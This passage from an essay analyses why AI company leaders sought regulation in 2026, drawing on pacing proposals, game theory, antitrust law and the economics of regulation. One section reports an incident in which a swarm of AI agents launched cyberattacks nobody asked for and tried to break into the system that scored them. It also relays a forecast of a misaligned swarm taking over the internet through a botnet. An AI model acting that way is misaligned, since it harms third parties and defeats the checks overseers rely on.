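Amodei called for mandatory testing again in June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that the risks had become undeniable, and his main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability could disrupt banks and critical infrastructure. President Trump had already signed an executive order on AI, but Amodei wanted it to go further and require testing, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported.

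In the essay's aviation-style scheme, Amodei would accept testing by either a public agency or private organisations that the government authorised and inspected. The government could block or reverse a release only because of the four dangers he listed, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Companies would also have to report safety incidents promptly and protect their model weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy of the model. He added that the most powerful systems might one day resemble nuclear material more than aeroplanes, and that harsher measures might then be necessary.

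Anthropic published a legislative framework with the essay, in which it proposed "surgical" preemption. States could keep regulating areas such as child safety and consumer protection, but federal law would override state law on the specific safety functions it covered. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that by October Anthropic had turned the framework into a draft bill and shown it to a few congressional offices.

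OpenAI's own framework, published in June, asked for a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that would become the government's main evaluator of frontier models and would also measure how far AI was speeding up its own development. The company also asked for a national plan to strengthen defences against cyberattacks and biological threats. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), an analyst's marked-up commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, objected that OpenAI had listed obligations without saying what order they should come in. The most important ones, such as evaluations for severe risks, had prerequisites that the company did not state. For example, a test has to be built before a legislator can usefully require companies to pass it.

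OpenAI made a fairly concrete request to the federal government five months before its better-known November post, where it named no role for government.

### The incident that changed Amodei's mind

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei explained that he saw no point in slowing AI down in 2023 because he could never get a good answer about what people would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively, so studying them for dangerous behaviour was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. By 2026, he thought researchers could learn a great deal from the models they had, and that one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

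He gave two reasons for the change of mind. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building the next AI. He believed this had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation of the incident in August.

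In Amodei's account, a swarm of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) launched cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, on targets unrelated to their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed. The agents also tried to break into the system that scored their performance. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

Amodei worried that a future swarm as badly misaligned as this one, but more capable at hacking, might take over much of the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He put that danger six to twelve months away. The incident is documented, but the forecast is his own extrapolation, and it assumes that AI capabilities will keep growing quickly while control of them does not.

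Amodei anticipated the objection that his main example was a competitor's accident. He wrote that it would be a mistake to treat the incident as one company's failure, disclosed that similar but less severe ones had happened at Anthropic, and urged every frontier company to act as if the OpenAI incident had been its own.

### Three steps in September

The plan that followed had three steps, each addressed to different people. In the first, every frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei took the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed to this step at once, and he asked governments to require it of the other companies.

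In the second step, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on common safety standards and the rate of progress, although competition law makes such coordination difficult. In the third, democracies would seek an understanding with authoritarian governments, as far as each side could verify the other's compliance. In his later summary, Amodei said he mainly had China in mind, and he paired cooperation on safety with continued limits on chip exports.

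The September plan combined a promise by Anthropic, a request for a law, a request for permission to coordinate and a hope for diplomacy. The promise is the only step Anthropic could take alone. It also makes it possible to check the others, because a limit on progress means little if outsiders can't see whether a company respects it.

Much of the industry welcomed the plan. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, agreed within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented. According to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards but insisted that pacing did not mean stopping innovation. The same month, he told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI.

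These replies contained weaker commitments than the essay. Agreeing with a direction on the day someone proposes it requires little, and Amodei was the only company leader who had taken on an immediate obligation. Employees had made the general request before their bosses did. In their July letter, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* reproduces the wording of that request.

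### The White House accord

The administration was hostile to the plan at first. "Washington called it a hoax," Parekh wrote. But on 29 September, seventeen days after the essay, company leaders signed the voluntary accord on super intelligence at the White House, which covered internal controls, audits and board oversight. Amodei later counted the accord as progress on his first step because it advocated measures similar to embedded evaluators across the industry.

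The accord was limited progress. In his September essay, Amodei had asked governments to *require* evaluators with employee-like access, which the accord can't do because it isn't binding. It resembles the White House commitments of July 2023, when companies had also asked for law and ended up making promises. The difference in 2026 was that Amodei, the most insistent of the signatories, kept asking for a law.

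### Three statements on one day

On 30 November 2026, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind spoke in favour of limits within hours of each other, but they asked for quite different things.

Amodei wanted an act of Congress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he outlined five principles for a federal law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

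1. **Risk assessments.** A company would have to assess a frontier model when it began training it or using it internally, and not only before selling it. A dangerous model can do harm, or fall into a thief's hands, before any customer sees it. The company would also disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or third parties they licensed, would test models for biological, cyber and national security risks and for loss of control. The government could block a release or stop a training run.
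3. **Embedded evaluators.** The first step of the September plan would become a legal duty.
4. **A speed limit.** A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, gives the proposed wait as perhaps 60 to 90 days.
5. **Pacing.** A company could not train or deploy a model past certain levels of capability unless its safety and security had improved to match.

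The power over training is the largest change from June, when Amodei asked only that government be able to block or reverse a release. Together, the second and fifth principles come close to what Parekh (2026) calls "a license to train" in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*. An agency could stop a model from being trained because its safeguards had fallen behind, even if it posed no imminent danger. Altman asked the Senate for nearly the same thing in 2023, but he had stopped asking by the time Amodei, a competitor, proposed it.

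Amodei had also considered enforcing pacing by capping the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable. He preferred capability thresholds because a company could get past one by making its model safer, so the rule would reward safety work. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that he suggested the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence as the enforcer, with new powers from Congress. To limit abuse, he asked for a defined administrative process instead of what he called arbitrary, secretive decisions.

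The speed limit applies only to a "significantly" more capable model, so much would depend on how the law defined that term. A company that improved its models in many small steps might never trigger the limit unless the law added the steps together. Anthropic adopted a trial version of the wait at the same time, but for 14 days rather than the 60 it asked Congress to require. It could have imposed the full 60 days on itself, but presumably chose less because its competitors would not be waiting too, which is Amodei's own argument for a law.

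Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei had changed his position on preemption since June. The June framework would have let federal law override state law on the safety functions it covered. He now wrote that "any federal bill should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*), and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also rejected the idea that obeying the new law should protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz, who criticizes Anthropic on many other points, strongly agreed with him on both in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Online services in the 1990s, by contrast, wanted immunity from lawsuits and federal laws that overrode the states.

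In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, may exceed human capabilities. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They wrote that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment.

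They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki had proposed the week before. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. It is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

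Perplexity appeals to people who don't trust each other because it is a single number that any company can compute on an agreed text. But Altman and Brockman also wanted the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which perplexity doesn't measure. Two models could predict text equally well even if one were much easier to supervise. The hard part of the proposal is deciding which level of perplexity corresponds to a loss of oversight.

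As Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI's post did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Parekh added that the post named no role for government. OpenAI's own reasoning seems to call for one. It wanted shared rules so that cautious companies would not fall behind reckless ones, and it noted that pausing its own training in September had put it at a competitive disadvantage. A voluntary agreement would not solve that problem, because a company that refuses to sign, or signs and cheats, still gains on the rest. The omission may only mean that the post was a starting point, as OpenAI called it, and Altman had asked governments for standards two months earlier. Still, the post left out the inspectors that he and Brockman had wanted in May 2023.

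Hassabis made the broadest and least detailed request. According to VandeHei and Allen, he endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI, and said he looked forward to working with governments "to get this balance right". Nearly every AI company could accept that principle without changing anything, because each would say it already controlled its models. The day before Hassabis's statement, Google DeepMind had credited AI self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Amodei's fourth principle would slow that process, but the pact Hassabis endorsed had not been written, so it was unclear whether it would affect self-improvement.

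### The other companies

Microsoft publicly supported regulation in general. Nadella had welcomed the September plan, and Suleyman made his general appeal for regulation in an interview the same week as the three statements.

Musk has been making such appeals for longer than most of his competitors. In March 2023 he signed an open letter that asked AI companies to pause training their strongest models for six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. Later that year he launched xAI, now part of SpaceX, to train strong models of his own. VandeHei and Allen report that in September 2026 he backed the direction of Amodei's plan but didn't offer a detailed plan himself.

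Meta's position is the hardest to classify among the large companies, though it would be a stretch to include its leaders among those pleading for regulation. Its chief scientist signed the employees' letter, but Parekh's list of the leaders who answered Amodei in September includes nobody from Meta. Meta made the voluntary commitments of 2023, but in 2025 it refused to sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, arguing that the code went beyond the law.

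Nvidia's Huang opposed the September plan outright. Nvidia sells the chips that most frontier companies use to train their models, so a cap on computing power would have directly reduced demand for them. Parekh notes that capability thresholds would not, at least not directly, so Amodei's November version removed one likely source of conflict with Nvidia. Amodei and Nvidia still disagreed about chip exports to China and open-source AI.

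### Law or agreement

The main requests differ most in what would happen to a company that ignored them.

| Date | Who asked | For what | Of whom | What would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Altman | Licences for the most capable AI | Congress | Loss of the licence |
| May 2023 | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever | International inspections, coordinated development | Governments and leading developers | Inspectors and audits |
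| July 2023 | Amodei | Safety tests before release | Congress | A legal requirement |
| 2025 | Amodei | National transparency standard | Congress and the White House | A legal duty to disclose |
| June 2026 | Amodei | Third-party testing for four dangers | Congress and the president | Government power to block or reverse a release |
| June 2026 | OpenAI | Stronger federal evaluation centre, duties for developers | Federal government | Federal evaluations |
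| September 2026 | Amodei | Embedded evaluators, limits on the rate of progress, talks with China | Companies and governments | Law for the evaluators; the rest undecided |
| November 2026 | Amodei | Five principles, including a speed limit | Congress | Government power to stop training or release |
| November 2026 | Altman and Brockman | Evolving limits on superintelligence | Other frontier companies | None named |
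| November 2026 | Hassabis | Global pact on human control | Governments | None named |

Amodei asked for legislation every time, and within about eighteen months he went from asking for disclosure to asking for government control over training. Altman began with the strictest request of anyone, but by 2025 he had argued against government approval. In late 2026 he was asking for limits again, mainly through shared standards. The common description of AI leaders begging for regulation fits Amodei's recent requests and Altman's 2023 testimony well, but it fits OpenAI's November post poorly.

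Even if OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to coordinate the pace of frontier AI development, they would need the government to relax antitrust laws for them to do so without legal risk. Netscape, by contrast, wanted the government to enforce those laws against a competitor.

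## The view that AI builders ask because they think AI is dangerous

AI builders say they ask for regulation because AI is too dangerous for any company to handle alone, and this is the simplest explanation. On this view, the people building the internet in 1995 had nothing comparable to fear, so they did not have this reason to ask for rules.

Amodei lists loss of control over AI systems, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption among the dangers, and thinks commercial competition can make them worse. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the employees' letter of July 2026, compared the coming surge in AI capabilities to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction", according to Axios. The letter was milder and didn't call for any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune (2026) that the signatories he had talked to wanted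 the option of slowing down later, with support from a third party, rather than a pause.

The argument that no company can manage this alone predates ChatGPT by more than three years. Amanda Askell, who has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, made it with colleagues in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). The paper argued that competition between AI companies could create a collective action problem, in which all of them would be better off cooperating but each thinks it will do better by defecting. So nobody invented the argument to suit the politics of 2026, although OpenAI already had a for-profit arm when the paper appeared.

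### A game between two companies

Suppose two AI companies must each choose whether to race or slow down, and each company's score reflects everything it cares about, including its profits and survival. If both race, each scores 2. If both slow down, each scores 6, because they still sell AI but run much less risk. If only one races, it takes most of the market and scores 8, while its cautious rival scores 0.

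If its rival slows down, a company earns 8 points by racing and 6 by slowing down. If its rival races, it earns 2 by racing and 0 by slowing down. Racing is better by 2 points either way, so the company races. Its rival reasons the same way, and they earn 2 each when they could have earned 6 each by both slowing down. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A government could change the outcome by imposing a penalty worth 3 points on any company that races.

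| Outcome | No penalty | Penalty of 3 for racing |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 6 each | 6 each |
| One races alone | 8 for the racer, 0 for the other | 5 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | −1 each |

If its rival slows down, a company now earns 5 by racing and 6 by slowing down. If its rival races, it earns −1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. Slowing down is therefore better whatever the rival does, and any penalty above 2 would have the same effect. If the law works, neither company incurs the penalty, and each earns 4 points more than if both had raced without the law. A company could therefore ask for such a law both sincerely and out of self-interest.

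Askell and her colleagues named five factors that make cooperation more likely. Four correspond to changes in the game's numbers: a bigger reward when everyone cooperates, a smaller loss for anyone who cooperates alone, a smaller gain from cheating, and a worse result when everyone cheats. The fifth, trust, has no effect by itself in this game, because a company certain that its rival would slow down could still earn 8 by racing.

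The game may understate how willing leaders who truly fear the technology would be to slow down. They would count the chance of a catastrophe against those 8 points, because winning the market is worth little to a company that then loses control of its product. If that fear brought the 8 below 6, slowing down would be the best response to a rival that also slowed down, and the companies would need proof of each other's restraint more than a penalty. Anthropic described its position in roughly these terms in June 2026. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the company as expecting to slow down or temporarily pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same.

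Whether there is a dilemma depends on how dangerous racing is. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players earn 2 each per round when both are unsafe and 1 each when both are safe, so without any risk of disaster they should both be unsafe. Mutual safety becomes the better outcome once a player who is always unsafe has more than about a 13% chance of losing everything. That threshold follows from the experiment's payoffs and isn't an estimate for real AI, but it helps explain why people who agree about competition can disagree about regulation. With those payoffs, somebody who put the risk at 1% would think companies that chose safety were giving up progress for very little, while somebody who put it at 25% would think competition was pushing companies into an outcome that was worse for all of them.

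Real companies also face this choice repeatedly. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-maximising firms that keep adjusting their speed, from a complete pause to a flat-out race, and examines when they can maintain a safe pace without government intervention. With the numbers above, they sometimes can. Suppose each company slows down until the other one races, and then races for ever. Cheating gains a company 2 points in the first round but loses it 4 in every later round, so the company does better by not cheating if it values each round at more than a third as much as the one before.

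This arrangement works only if each company can quickly see what the other is doing and can retaliate later. Recursive self-improvement threatens the second condition, because a company that used its AI to get far enough ahead might never face retaliation. The argument for a law is strongest in that case.

### The legal obstacle to a private deal

The companies could also try to agree among themselves, but American law makes this risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harms. But they condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, without considering any justification. Felstead explains that a coordinated pause is, on its face, an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

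A safety defense might not help even under the rule of reason. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, a professional engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy" of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from them. But a company would still risk years of litigation and triple damages.

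The legal risk grows as a deal to pause becomes more dependable. If each company decides for itself to pause, there is no agreement to prosecute. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and its competitors pause work on similar models. Companies that formally agreed to this with each other would run a high risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. According to Felstead, the commitments, notifications, checks and punishments for cheating that make a pause work would also prove in court that the competitors had made an agreement.

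Six days after Amodei's September essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs relied almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that companies would need a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one, and OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that its cooperation with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun some weeks earlier. The plaintiffs cited this sequence as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

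The plaintiffs opposed a private deal between the companies, but they did not allege that the safety fears were fake. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they had no objection to the companies asking government for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption. If Congress ordered developers to stop at specified levels of capability, Felstead expects the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. So companies that sincerely wanted to slow down together would have a good legal reason to ask for legislation.

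### When biologists stopped their own work

Scientists had restrained dangerous research before, most famously in biology. In the early 1970s, researchers learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, and some feared that altered bacteria might escape and make people ill. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter in Science that asked colleagues to put off the riskiest experiments with this recombinant DNA. Time's *DOOMSDAY* describes these experiments as ones that involved animal tumour viruses or would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium.

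In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA research. Most concluded that the research should go ahead under strict guidelines.

They wanted expert guidance and money from government. Berg's letter had asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, to set up an advisory committee and draw up guidelines. The NIH issued the guidelines in 1976, and a laboratory that broke them could lose its grant. Many biologists wanted to avoid legislation. New York's legislature passed a restrictive bill, which Governor Hugh Carey vetoed in the summer of 1977 only after "furious lobbying" by biologists, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015). Senator Edward Kennedy's bill for a national commission, similar to the one that regulated atomic energy,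 died in the House of Representatives.

The moratorium is good evidence that fear will make researchers delay work they badly want to do, even when money is at stake. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, while the moratorium was in force. But researchers in the same field then fought rules that politicians would write, so fear of a technology doesn't necessarily make its builders want a law. Amodei is asking Congress for far more than Berg's group did.

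The biologists also had an easier task. Their moratorium lasted seven months and covered a few types of experiment, at a time when almost nobody had a product to sell. Their main funder could enforce the guidelines by withholding grants, which no agency can do to Anthropic or OpenAI. Their case also shows that sincere experts can overestimate a danger. The accidents they feared did not happen, so the NIH began to relax its rules in 1978.

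### Why build it, and why not stop?

Amodei defends building AI despite its dangers. In the second of his essays on pacing, he argues that the chance of disaster depends a lot on how carefully developers train, test and guard their models, so building AI is unlike rolling dice, where the odds are fixed. In his view, if careful companies stayed out, less careful ones or authoritarian states would build it anyway.

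Amodei also thinks a careful company can improve the others, through what he calls a race to the top. When someone turns down competing offers to join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks that person to tell the other companies why. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

The answer is coherent, but it has drawbacks that Amodei partly admits. A company has the most influence on others when it leads, and by leading it speeds up the whole field. Felstead notes that each company may believe it is more careful than its competitors, and each will then conclude that it should keep going. If they all reason this way, the field may move about as fast as it would if none of them were worried, and Amodei's answer doesn't solve this problem.

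The answer also suits Anthropic's finances. Karpf pointed out that when Amodei called for pacing, Anthropic was winning the race, had just had two profitable quarters and was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf's case didn't depend on Amodei being insincere. People often sincerely believe what is convenient for them, though such beliefs deserve extra suspicion.

In the game, a worried company doesn't stop alone because slowing down while its rival races would take it from 2 points to 0, and the rival would keep racing. Felstead reports that Anthropic made a similar argument in June 2026. It said a lone pause would change which company was in front without creating any wider process for deciding what to do, and might let the least cautious developers catch up. The 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with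 catastrophic risks. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including Musk, but no lab paused. The game predicts this result, but the same thing would happen if the labs simply didn't want to pause.

Companies can stop alone for a while. Altman said that OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios, and Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks in November. A company with a comfortable lead can give up some of it to be cautious, so the leading company has the weakest excuse for not stopping. But stopping doesn't make its competitors stop, and people who fear a catastrophe would care about that most, since it makes little difference to them whose model causes it.

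American law has a similar limit, because a penalty from Congress would not reach a Chinese company. Axios reports that American labs and policymakers fear China would take the lead if they slowed down alone. The two-company game supports a national law only if the companies outside that law's reach are far enough behind, or if governments can reach an agreement with each other.

### The same game describes a cartel

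The same numbers could apply to two oil producers deciding whether to restrict output as to two AI builders deciding whether to slow down. Both producers earn more if both pump less, but each is tempted to cheat, and a government that punished overproduction would solve their problem. So a company that asks for penalties on itself isn't necessarily acting in the public interest.

Many people in Washington were suspicious for this reason. In September 2026, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption "a ruse". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported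 that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption, considerably more than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay.

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether competitors who slow down for safety need special protection. Most rejected an exemption from antitrust law but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another also opposed an exemption, and recommended regulating AI in advance because the major developers had shown that they lacked the right incentives. Someone who takes this last position can distrust the companies completely and still agree with them that there should be a law.

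Defenders of the companies can reply that the game includes only the two players. An oil cartel gains at its customers' expense, but if AI companies avoided a real catastrophe, their customers would benefit along with everyone else. That reply works only if the catastrophe was reasonably likely, which is the point in dispute. Defenders can also cite terms that an ordinary cartel would be unlikely to request. Amodei, for example, wants outside evaluators inside his company and a government that can stop its training runs. But a leading company might accept a lot of inspection in exchange for a rule that kept its rivals behind it.

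The game can't show which motive a company has, because a company that fears disaster and one that wants less competition would both ask for a limit that binds everyone. The same executive can also have both motives. Telling them apart requires evidence of what companies do when a rule would hurt them more than it hurts their competitors.

### What internet builders knew about danger

Internet builders also saw some danger in their technology. On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released the worm that led the network's overseers to write their ethics policy. It entered computers by guessing passwords and through flaws in two common programs, one for email and one for looking up users. It destroyed no files. Morris designed it to check whether a machine already had a copy, but to install itself one time in seven even if the machine reported having one,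 in case administrators had faked the answer. This was far too often, and copies piled up until machines could do nothing else. The usual estimate is that the worm infected 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet, although this was little more than a guess.

The engineers welcomed the government's help with the response. The Defense Department's research agency soon paid for an emergency response centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Prosecutors charged Morris under a 1986 computer crime law, and a judge sentenced him to probation, community service and a fine of about $10,000. But the engineers' ethics policy did not propose requiring anyone to test software before releasing it.

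Clark was asking about cyber-terrorists in 1992, and in May 1998 members of the hacker group L0pht told a Senate committee that they could make the internet unusable within half an hour. So internet builders knew a good deal about security and misuse, but few of them expected harm on the scale of a pandemic or a war. In the worst attack they had experienced, people lost some days of work, and then administrators cleaned the machines and fixed the flaws.

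The OpenAI incident that alarmed Amodei probably did less direct damage than the Morris worm, and the botnet he imagines resembles a much larger and more capable worm. The two groups of builders differed mainly in what they expected to come next. A worm in 1988 stayed as capable as its programmer had made it, whereas Amodei expects the next generation of AI agents to be much more capable than the last. He therefore wants a law mostly because of this forecast, and someone who rejected it could respond to the same incident by asking only for better security.

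## The view that the requests are business strategy

A company can profit from a rule it has to obey, and economists have been explaining how since the 1970s. Their theories, drawn from industries such as airlines, coal and chemicals, don't depend on whether anyone is lying about a danger. If the theories apply to AI, Altman and Amodei could have a reason to ask for regulation even if they expected no catastrophe.

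### How a rule can pay

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A government can, for example, fix prices or keep out new competitors, which companies can't legally do themselves. A few companies each gain a lot from such rules, so they organise to get them, while millions of customers each lose too little to fight them. Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air routes, had not allowed a single new major airline since its creation in 1938. Economists call it regulatory capture when regulation serves the regulated industry rather than the public.

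The licence Altman proposed in 2023 looks a lot like the kind of rule Stigler had in mind, since companies would have needed an agency's permission to build the most capable AI. Amodei prefers to compare his own plan to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft as safe. Aviation gives some support to both sides. From 1978 Congress phased out the Civil Aeronautics Board's power over routes and fares but kept the safety rules, and new airlines appeared, so safety rules need not close a market. But the FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of them crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

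Steven Salop and David Scheffman described a second mechanism in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A rule that raises a company's costs can still benefit the company if it raises competitors' costs by more. Suppose a rule costs a large company $1 per unit and its smaller rivals $5. If the rivals raise their prices by $3 to recover part of this, the large company can also charge $3 more and make an extra $2 on each unit it sells. This can work even if the rivals stay in business. When Philip Morris supported a 2009 law that put cigarettes under federal regulation, competitors called it the Marlboro Monopoly Act because they expected its limits on advertising to protect the leading brand.

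Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, wrote about the coalitions behind regulation. His 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists* took its name from two groups that favored laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers benefited because the laws shut their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws, so the bootleggers never had to argue for them in public. In June 2023 Marc Andreessen, by then a venture capitalist, applied the idea to AI. He cast people who sincerely feared the technology as the Baptists, and chief executives who would profit from a cartel protected by regulation as the bootleggers.

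In AI, the same person could be both Yandle's "Baptist", who supports a law on moral grounds, and his "bootlegger", who profits from it. Yandle's theory also leaves open whether the law is a good one. DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, came to support an international phase-out in the late 1980s, when it was well placed to sell the substitutes. Its motives were partly commercial, but the phase-out has helped the ozone layer recover.

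The last mechanism is to offer mild restraints to avoid a strict law. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled it in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). Suppose a strict law would be worth 30 points to the public, but campaigning for it would cost 10, for a net gain of 20. If companies voluntarily offer restraints worth 21, the law would add only 9 more, so a campaign is no longer worth its cost. The companies escape the strict law, and the public is slightly better off than if it had fought for one, provided the companies keep their promises after the campaigners stop pressing them. The economists also found that companies cut toxic emissions more in American states where more people belonged to conservation groups, as the model predicts.

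The internet companies that formed a privacy alliance in 1998, when a law looked likely, behaved much as this model predicts. Anthropic's record fits it only in part. Amodei described the company as "ambivalent" about SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and the next year it supported the milder SB 53. But in June 2026 Anthropic asked for the government to have the power to block models, and noted that this went beyond any proposal then in Congress. A company trying to head off a strict law would be unlikely to start by proposing one, unless it feared something much worse, such as a long ban on training.

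### Danger as advertising

A cruder charge is that the warnings are advertising, which can work even if no law passes. An executive who warns that a product could disrupt the banking system is also telling investors and customers how powerful it is. In the June framework, for example, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had discovered thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. This was a good argument for regulation, and it would have been an equally good argument for buying the model to check one's own software.

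The investor Gavin Baker made the opposite complaint, that Amodei was making business harder by feeding the public's hostility to AI, which was stirring up opposition to data centres (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*). Amodei replied that the industry faced "a crisis of trust" and could not escape it with cheerful marketing. He thought a fairer criticism was that AI companies, including his own, had not yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world.

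Both effects may be real, because the companies that buy powerful models and the voters who oppose data centres are mostly different people. Kahn reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, more than seven times its pace at the end of 2025. Years of warnings evidently didn't scare customers away. The warnings may not have attracted many customers either, since much of the growth came from strong demand for the company's coding tools.

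### A cost of $20 million a year

Most of the critics' case rests on fixed costs, which stay the same however much a company sells. Suppose a law requires tests, audits and reports that cost $20 million a year. That would pay 50 people about $400,000 each, the salary Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise for entry-level jobs. The table shows the share of its revenue each company would spend on complying.

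| Annual revenue | Share with no exemption | Share with an exemption below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 20% | 0% |
| $499 million | 4% | 0% |
| $600 million | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| $20 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| $65 billion | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The critics' argument is most convincing without an exemption, when the smallest company gives up a fifth of its revenue and the $20 billion company gives up a tiny share. With the exemption, the smallest company pays nothing, and companies just above the line pay the largest share of their revenue. The $600 million company pays 33 times as large a share as the $20 billion company, and it is probably the more likely of the two to be a serious challenger in a few years.

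The exemption also creates a cliff. A company whose sales grow from $499 million to $501 million takes on a $20 million cost for $2 million in extra sales. Its founders might hold back growth for a while or sell the company to a larger one. Lawmakers could avoid the cliff by phasing duties in or by charging for tests in proportion to revenue.

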